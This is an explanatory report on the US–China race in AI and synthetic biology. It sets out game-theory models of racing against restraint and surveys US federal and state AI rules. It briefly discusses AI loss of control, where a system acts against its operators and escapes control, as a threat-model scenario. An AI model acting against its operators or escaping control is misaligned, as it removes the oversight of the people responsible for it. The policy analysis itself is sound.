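# Racing to lead in AI and synthetic biology while regulating their risks

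## Why leading and regulating pull against each other

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology are frontier technologies, meaning that they are at the edge of what is possible and their benefits and dangers are still uncertain. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, including from DNA made to order. Governments want their countries to lead in both fields, and they also want rules that keep either from causing a disaster. These aims conflict because following rules usually takes time and money, so a country that accepts them may fall behind one that does not.

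The United States and China acted on both aims within one week of November 2026. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes this as part of an effort to keep an edge over China. Three days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed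 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents also disagreed about rules more broadly. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### What a lead is worth, and what the rules are for

A leading state expects military advantage: better weapons, better intelligence, and less fear that a rival will surprise it. It also expects income, because the firms that first make a useful model or medicine sell it to everyone else, and it expects to write the standards that others adopt. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that the United States first establish safeguards at home and then extend them through treaties and shared technical standards, a sequence that suits a country whose technology others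 already want.

The dangers come from the same tools. Gene editing can help cure sickle cell disease and can also make a virus more lethal. Specialists call such technology dual use, meaning usable both for civilian benefit and for weapons or other serious harm. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give examples of what regulators worry about in biology:

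- Accidents. In 2016 a graduate student in a high-containment laboratory at Washington University pricked her finger while working on a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. She reported it only after she fell ill and doctors diagnosed her.
- Misuse. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon sickened 751 people by putting salmonella in salad bars.
- Engineered pathogens. An exercise at Johns Hopkins University suggested that an engineered bioweapon could kill up to 150 million people, though Patrick and Barton still rate the chance of human extinction this way as vanishingly low.

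AI has its own risks of accidents and misuse, and the further risk of loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Xi referred to this in Shenzhen when he said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Much of this damage would spread beyond the country that caused it. By March 2020, the virus behind COVID-19 had reached nearly every country in the world. Shared harm, meaning damage that falls on rivals as well as on the state responsible, strongly affects whether rivals can restrain themselves.

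### How rules cost a lead and how they support one

The most obvious disadvantage of regulation is delay, because a firm that must pass a safety review before releasing a product releases it later than a competitor that skips the review. Audits and incident reports also show outsiders how a product works and where it fails, and some of that knowledge may reach a rival. Firms can move their laboratories and taxes to a country with lighter rules, and customers can move their business even more easily. The Belfer Center report notes that US rules on screening DNA orders do not bind every private supplier, so a supplier that checks its customers competes with others that don't have to. The report also describes AI companies' voluntary safeguards as vulnerable to competitive pressure, so the same problem arises within a single country.

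These burdens are hard to measure, and a firm that dislikes a rule has reason to exaggerate them. Rules can also help a country stay ahead by preventing disasters. A bad accident could lead governments to close laboratories, investors to leave, and legislators to rush out harsher rules, which could set a field back further than the precaution that would have averted it. Rules can also support public trust, which medical research depends on. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health opened a programme to collect health data from a million or more volunteers. In 2023 intruders obtained genetic and ancestry data on millions of customers of the testing company 23andMe. A country that wants to lead in medicine needs people to keep volunteering their data, and they have more reason to do so if the law protects it.

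Predictability also matters, because companies can plan around a strict rule if they expect it to last. The November chip rule also repealed an earlier rule that the Commerce Department had already said it would not enforce (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Between that announcement and the repeal, anyone building a data centre had to guess which rules would apply.

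The Belfer Center report treats both excessive and weak regulation as threats to national security, because excessive rules could slow American medicine and AI, while weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse. "Regulation slows innovation" is therefore too simple an account. The report takes American dominance as a premise, though, and a reader who doubts that premise would weigh speed against caution differently.

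### The security dilemma

A government may conclude that a rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks at home and still hesitate to adopt it, because it cannot make its rival adopt the same rule. The standard account of this problem is political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which starts from the absence of any authority above states that could enforce an agreement between them. Without such an authority, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. This security dilemma can arise even when no state is an aggressor. Britain before the First World War wanted a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy also threatened every country with a coast, trade or colonies.

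Governments make the problem worse when they misread each other. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's objections as proof of hostile intent.

In Jervis's account, the dilemma comes mainly from a state's fear of being exploited if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. American officials argued over whether the United States was in that position when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought it had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Much of today's argument about AI is likewise about how much harm a rival's lead would do and how quickly.

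The chip rule has some of these features. American officials presented it as closing a gap in existing controls. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* said that China had to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". But this is not a pure security dilemma, in which both sides would happily keep things as they are. The United States openly wants to stay ahead and China wants to catch up, so part of the conflict is ordinary rivalry that reassurance would not remove.

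*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* identifies two conditions that ease the dilemma: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Dual use makes the second condition hard to meet, because a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to make vaccines can look much like one that studies them to make weapons.

### A race in numbers

Game theory can show when fear of exploitation keeps states from restraining themselves. In this example, two states, A and B, each choose either to race, putting speed first, or to restrain themselves by accepting rules that slow them down. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

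| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A gets 1 more by racing in either case, so A races whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone, is for both to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that a state should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, but uses a matrix of this kind to explain that view.

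The table leaves out shared harm. Suppose racing can cause a disaster in which each state loses 10. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if one state races and 20 percent if both do. Each state's expected loss is then 1.5 if either state races alone and 2 if both race. Subtracting these losses gives a new table.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

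Now A does better to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2.5), and still does better to race if B races (0 against −0.5). The game therefore has two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race. This is a trust game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains, and races only if it fears the other won't. Jervis calls it the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag together but go hungry if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

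The same shared loss deters the first state from racing but not the second. Racing always increases a state's advantage by 1. The first state to race adds 1.5 to its own expected loss, which is more than it gains, while the second adds only 0.5 because most of the danger is already there. This is also why unilateral restraint, slowing down without a matching commitment from the rival, looks unattractive even to a government that takes the danger seriously.

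With these payoffs, A should restrain if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is above one half, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. With the payoffs in the first table, A should race however confident it is that B will restrain.

The sizes of the losses matter too. If a lone racer's expected loss were below 1, each side would still be tempted to race while its rival held back. With a loss of 0.5 from racing alone and 2 from racing together, for example, the game becomes what game theorists call Chicken. Each side would like to race alone but would rather give way than race together, so each tries to convince the other that it will not back down.

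Researchers disagree about which game describes the real race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous to the racers that it is a trust game (the paper's term is "trust dilemma"). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that even an enormous shared catastrophe need not deter anyone when the winner takes almost everything. The worked game suggests how this could happen. If A is certain that B will race, A suffers the loss of 1.5 whatever it does, so the only danger that affects its decision is the danger it would add by racing too.

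Rivals may not prefer joint restraint to an unsafe race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two unsafe developers earn more per round than two safe ones. Two safe developers earn more overall only when the maximum risk that unsafe play can build up exceeds about 13 percent.

The two games need different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, neither side can rely on a promise unless something changes the payoffs. In a trust game, each side mainly needs evidence about the other. For trust games, Jervis recommends inspection and splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check on the other before it risks much. He also found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward the Persian–Afghan border. It considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone,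 and both building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and it favoured the railway.

### Chips and DNA

AI and synthetic biology differ in what governments can inspect. Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes large numbers of scarce chips, and only a few large firms can afford them. Governments can count the chips and question the owners of data centres. The new American rule sets its threshold by the total computing power that a data centre makes available to a Chinese company, wherever the data centre is.

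Synthetic biology gives regulators fewer such points of control. Patrick and Barton note that sequencing, or reading the DNA of, the first human genome took thirteen years and cost $2.7 billion, while sequencing one now takes less than a day and costs about $600. Building a working pathogen is much harder, and the Belfer Center report stresses that the need for laboratories, trained staff, equipment and testing is still a barrier, though a weaker one than before. But companies and laboratories all over the world work in synthetic biology, viral genomes are short enough to be comparatively easy to make, and a buyer can split a suspicious DNA order into innocent-looking fragments.

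The two-player game therefore fits AI better than biology. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could cover most of the firms able to train a frontier model today. It would do little about a small group with a laboratory, and as Patrick and Barton observe, a group that welcomes the end of the world does not fear retaliation as a government does. Shared harm is clearest in biology, since an epidemic spreads regardless of who started it, but governments would also find it hardest to check each other's compliance there.

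This contrast can change, because a trained model is easier to spread than the chips that trained it. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it and run it without the developer's safeguards. The Belfer Center report identifies this as a particular problem for biology, because language models and open-source biological tools can already help inexperienced people search the literature and troubleshoot laboratory work. A country that loosens its AI rules to stay ahead may therefore also weaken its defences against engineered pathogens.

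## What formal models of a technology race show

In the games above, each state either raced or held back, and the danger was fixed in advance. In other models, competitors decide how careful to be, so the danger depends on their choices. These models show how the danger might change with the number of competitors, what they know about one another and how much each minds losing. Researchers choose the numbers in them to make a mechanism visible, not to forecast, and several conclusions reverse when the numbers change.

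### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, which many later papers extend, of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

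A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's AI works safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

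- It can concede. The leader's AI works safely with probability s, so conceding is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works safely with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ.

The follower benefits from overtaking if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, but no higher, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

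With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. The follower could win by cutting its safety to 0.05, but it would gain nothing, because conceding is also worth 0.05, or (1 − 0.8) × 0.25. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety and risk are both 50 percent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. In the 75 percent case, the leader knows how dangerous its project is but cannot take even slightly more care without losing to a follower that takes far less.

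### Why more teams and more information can add danger

Adding teams usually shrinks the leader's lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams, the best team leads the second best by μ/(n + 1) on average. If μ is 0.6, the average lead is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. At an enmity of 0.8, going from two teams to five raises the average risk of disaster from 75 to 87.5 percent.

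Two recent models of competing firms support this result in different ways. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

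Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts from the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. If adding laboratories leaves the industry's total danger at a given pace unchanged, each laboratory bears a smaller part of it and races harder. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

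The effect of information is less intuitive. The table below gives the average risk of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. A larger μ means that differences in skill matter more relative to corner-cutting.

| What each team knows | μ = 0.6 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 62.5% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 27% |
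| Both teams' capabilities | 75% | 35% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about where they stand, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only make its own victory more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, so a reckless team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close behind, even if both are strong. Public information is more dangerous when μ is 2, because two close teams are then more common than two weak ones, but less dangerous when μ is 0.6.

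Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower it if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

### How decisive a small lead is

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states for a new military technology, such as powerful AI or a biological weapon. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55 percent when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. The 2013 model is the case where m is infinite.

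Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a state gains more by cutting corners when a small lead settles the race. Decisiveness also affects whether openness is dangerous. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. In a less decisive race, close rivals who know each other's capabilities realise that cutting corners would gain them little, and they become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks. As in the earlier results, total ignorance is never riskier than each state knowing only its own capability.

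This suggests that disclosure should help early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and could do harm near the end of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the change with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American officials could forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending then rose sharply, and scientists worked in secret.

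The authors also use Cold War cases to show both effects of information:

- In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he gave no proof. American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
- The Sputnik satellite, also launched in 1957, was a public demonstration by a rival of similar ability. The United States sped up its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later.

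These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. The judgments of decisiveness are based on what officials said at the time, and each case was chosen to show a particular combination of openness and distance between rivals. The missile case also fits imperfectly, because much of that race was about building more missiles, while the model is about being first to a new technology.

In the analysis so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests add to the danger, both states become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This version fits biology better, since a pathogen can escape from either state's laboratory, whichever wins.

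*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, and enmity matters there too. In the model, a follower that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

Sharing research findings with rivals is different from telling them how far a project has got. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. They would therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In his main example, the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists grows from 18 months to 69. Gan notes that real open releases come late, leave some research out and also reach foreign rivals.

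### The argument for a trust game

Winning is always the best outcome for a competitor in the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this is wrong for a race to superintelligence. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. Advocates of racing need both premises, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

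A race to superintelligence could lead to war. If the leader's project could produce an advantage that defeats a nuclear deterrent, its rival has reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. The rival might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing either. The leader could try to hide the project, but a project that large would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

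An AI system able to defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. It would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up, and it would be hardest to control when improving that fast.

The few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

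In Katzke and Futerman's example, each of two states gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust game in which a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could survive even if each side could only imperfectly check that the other was complying.

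The threshold is low because joint restraint is assumed to be worth 10. If it were worth 3, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth less than the 2 that a lone racer gets, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Another example in the paper shows why a state that fears superintelligence might still race to build it. In the example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent, it would hold back.

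*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion from *The Manhattan Trap* because it assumes that the danger is the same whether a player moves or waits, whereas in *The Manhattan Trap* joint restraint removes the danger. The papers therefore disagree largely about whether a state's restraint would reduce the total danger or someone else would cause it anyway.

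Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence. If AI brought only gradual gains, other states could keep up and no one would get a decisive advantage, so both the case for this race and their reply to it would fail. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could reveal military secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to identify because it would need enormous data centres.

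### When a pause would serve a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a pause becomes rational. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 that has not been through peer review. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Their model has four variables:

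- Δ is the capability gap between the leading state and the follower.
- W is the winner's advantage. A state gets 1 for a safe win and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, so W works like enmity.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence. It can be greater than 1, meaning that a catastrophe would be worse than a safe win would be good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a capability lead guarantees victory.

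In the model, each state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races, which gives it more speed and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers. In one set of results, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, while typical estimates for extinction itself were around 5 percent. These answers concern the risk from advanced AI as a whole, not the risk a state would add by racing instead of pausing.

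The model has four possible outcomes:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, the two states are in a trust game.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

The paper's formulas show how severe a catastrophe (C) must be for each outcome. In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, two equally capable states race if C is below about 1.6, are in a trust game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause regardless if it is above 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. With W at 1, raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by racing when victory depends more on luck.

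A capability gap can make a joint pause fail. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, equal states could pause together if they trusted each other. If one state leads by 0.2, it pauses, but the follower races and wins about 38 percent of the time. In the 2013 model, a larger lead always made the leader safer, but in this model it can also leave the follower with a reason to gamble.

The "pause" in these formulas is milder than the moratorium in the paper's argument. Even if both states pause, one of them still wins and gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. A real moratorium would delay superintelligence for both and might end without anyone knowing how to build it safely. Similarly, σ measures luck in the formulas, since one state always wins, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

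Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is evidence of growing concern, but it does not show whether the US or Chinese government puts C above or below the thresholds.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Competitors in these models choose once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 to 1. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than a firm's full speed. Pacing means advancing capabilities only as fast as safety can keep up.

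Let D be the distance by which the more capable firm is ahead of safety. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, is

- λ(D) = 0 if D is zero or less;
- λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D is greater than zero.

Here λ₀ is any sudden jump in danger when capability passes safety, and φ(D) is the part of the danger that can grow as the distance D between them increases. A disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops research while its capability is ahead of safety stays in danger until safety catches up.

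A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability advances and falls at the smaller rate β as its rival's does. Future profits lose value at rate r. Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. If both pace forever, each dollar of current yearly profit gives the firm a total value of

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, the value is

1/(r − (α − β) + λ_eff).

The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant hazard that would reduce the firm's value as much as the changing hazard of the actual race. Comparing the two expressions shows that both firms do at least as well by pacing when

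λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth they give up by slowing down together. In one of the authors' examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.5. The effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, so both firms prefer to pace. (These are illustrative rates, and the unit of time is arbitrary.)

They may still race. When both slow down, each loses some growth of its own but benefits from its rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down alone gets no such benefit, so it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. An effective hazard of 0.9 justifies slowing together but not slowing alone. This produces three regions:

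| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The middle region is a trust game. In the lowest region, the firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. But this preference reflects only their own profits, and people outside the firms could lose far more in a disaster.

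Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing. If safety starts far behind, the leading firm would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so it keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a rival can see a firm's new model only when the firm deploys it, after a delay of L. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. In the middle region, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability exceeds safety, the longest delay that allows pacing to last is about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09. Both firms would prefer to pace in either case, but a longer delay would make racing secretly too attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators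 inside the firms could shorten the delay. Evaluators would not help in the lowest region, where the firms prefer to race.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion for firms that cannot restart once they stop. When monitoring is very poor, news that one firm has stopped may reach the other too late for it to stop in return, and both may race until disaster. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when trust, meaning belief that the rival is rational, is low enough.

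The effect of information depends on whether rivals still have time to respond. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge whether they need to cut corners to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can make its restraint depend on its rival's actions, but only if it can see them.

Both papers model firms. In a footnote to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think the results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. Unlike these firms, states fear conquest as well as lost income, and they can attack a rival's laboratories. If a state cares mainly about its position relative to its rival, β is close to α. The lower cutoff then approaches zero while the upper one stays fixed, which widens the range in which both racing and pacing are possible.

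### What the models assume

None of these authors has measured the payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues assume that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, Katzke and Futerman make joint restraint five times as valuable as winning alone, and Roussel and colleagues leave the cost of catastrophe open. These choices largely determine which game the competitors are playing. Governments' public statements are poor evidence of the true payoffs, because a government that wants its rival to give way has reason to exaggerate its willingness to race.

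The models of states also treat each country as a single decision-maker. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between two players, the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem, because American parties compete for power every four years and may favour short-term policies that harm the country's long-term interests. Private companies also do much of the research, so a government that promised to slow down would have to restrain several competing companies. In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all laboratories.

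Finally, the models assume that everyone knows how the danger works. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team knows exactly how much safety it gives up for speed. Gan's main example assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He describes his inputs as illustrative. Real governments may disagree about the risk as well as about each other's intentions. If one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms believed the effective hazard was 0.9 and the other believed it was 0.4, the second would prefer that both firms race than that both pace, even if it could monitor its rival's capabilities perfectly. Better evidence about the danger might change that preference.

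## United States: AI rules under the aim of staying ahead of China

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both said as president that the United States had to lead China in AI. Biden concluded that the government should know what the most powerful models could do, whereas Trump concluded that it should avoid hindering developers. Federal policy has followed Trump's view since 2025, but several states have passed their own safety laws. By early December 2026, Congress had not decided which approach should prevail.

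### From reporting duties to "dominance"

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. No developer was then known to have used that much computing. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence.

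In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects the arguments that officials and companies made for such steps. It quotes Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, who said a week after the revocation that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks was applying the usual objection to unilateral restraint to a duty to send test results to the government.

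Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. Its stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and it placed no duties on developers. It required officials to find and undo any actions under Biden's order that hindered this aim, and to write a plan within 180 days. The resulting AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, was published in July 2025 and listed more than 90 measures. Many were meant to speed up the building of data centres, spread AI through government and sell American AI abroad. The plan also advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI-related money.

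Some safety work remained. The plan called for the government to work with developers to test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, and for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The office responsible for testing models began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The law firm WilmerHale notes that it has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the firm's lawyers expect the new Congress to ask what evaluations the office still does. The government can still test models, but since January 2025 no order has required developers to report their own results.

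### The states legislate anyway

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Abiri recounts that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The bill was an extreme form of federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because it included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband funding, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some Republican governors and senators opposed it, partly because their states had passed laws to protect children and musicians from misuse of AI.

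Trump pursued the same goal by executive order in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It required the Commerce Department to list state laws that the department considered onerous, and required agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. It also called for a legislative proposal for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order could work only through the courts, federal grants or Congress.

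California had by then passed SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage;
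- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- protect employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

A violation can cost up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The stricter version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The final version drops that ban and caps fines at $3 million.

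California had retreated in a similar way. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, to hire outside auditors and to hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky ways. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

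In both states, legislators dropped the rules that could have stopped a release and kept the duties to disclose. A developer must describe its precautions and report when something goes wrong, but it still decides what to release and when. The competitiveness argument is weakest against these duties, because writing a report takes staff time but does not delay a product.

Illinois added SB 315, and California followed SB 53 with SB 813, which deals with who should check developers' claims. As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Offering companies legal protection in return for accepting inspection is easier to defend in a race with China than simply requiring inspection.

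### Agents break into outside systems

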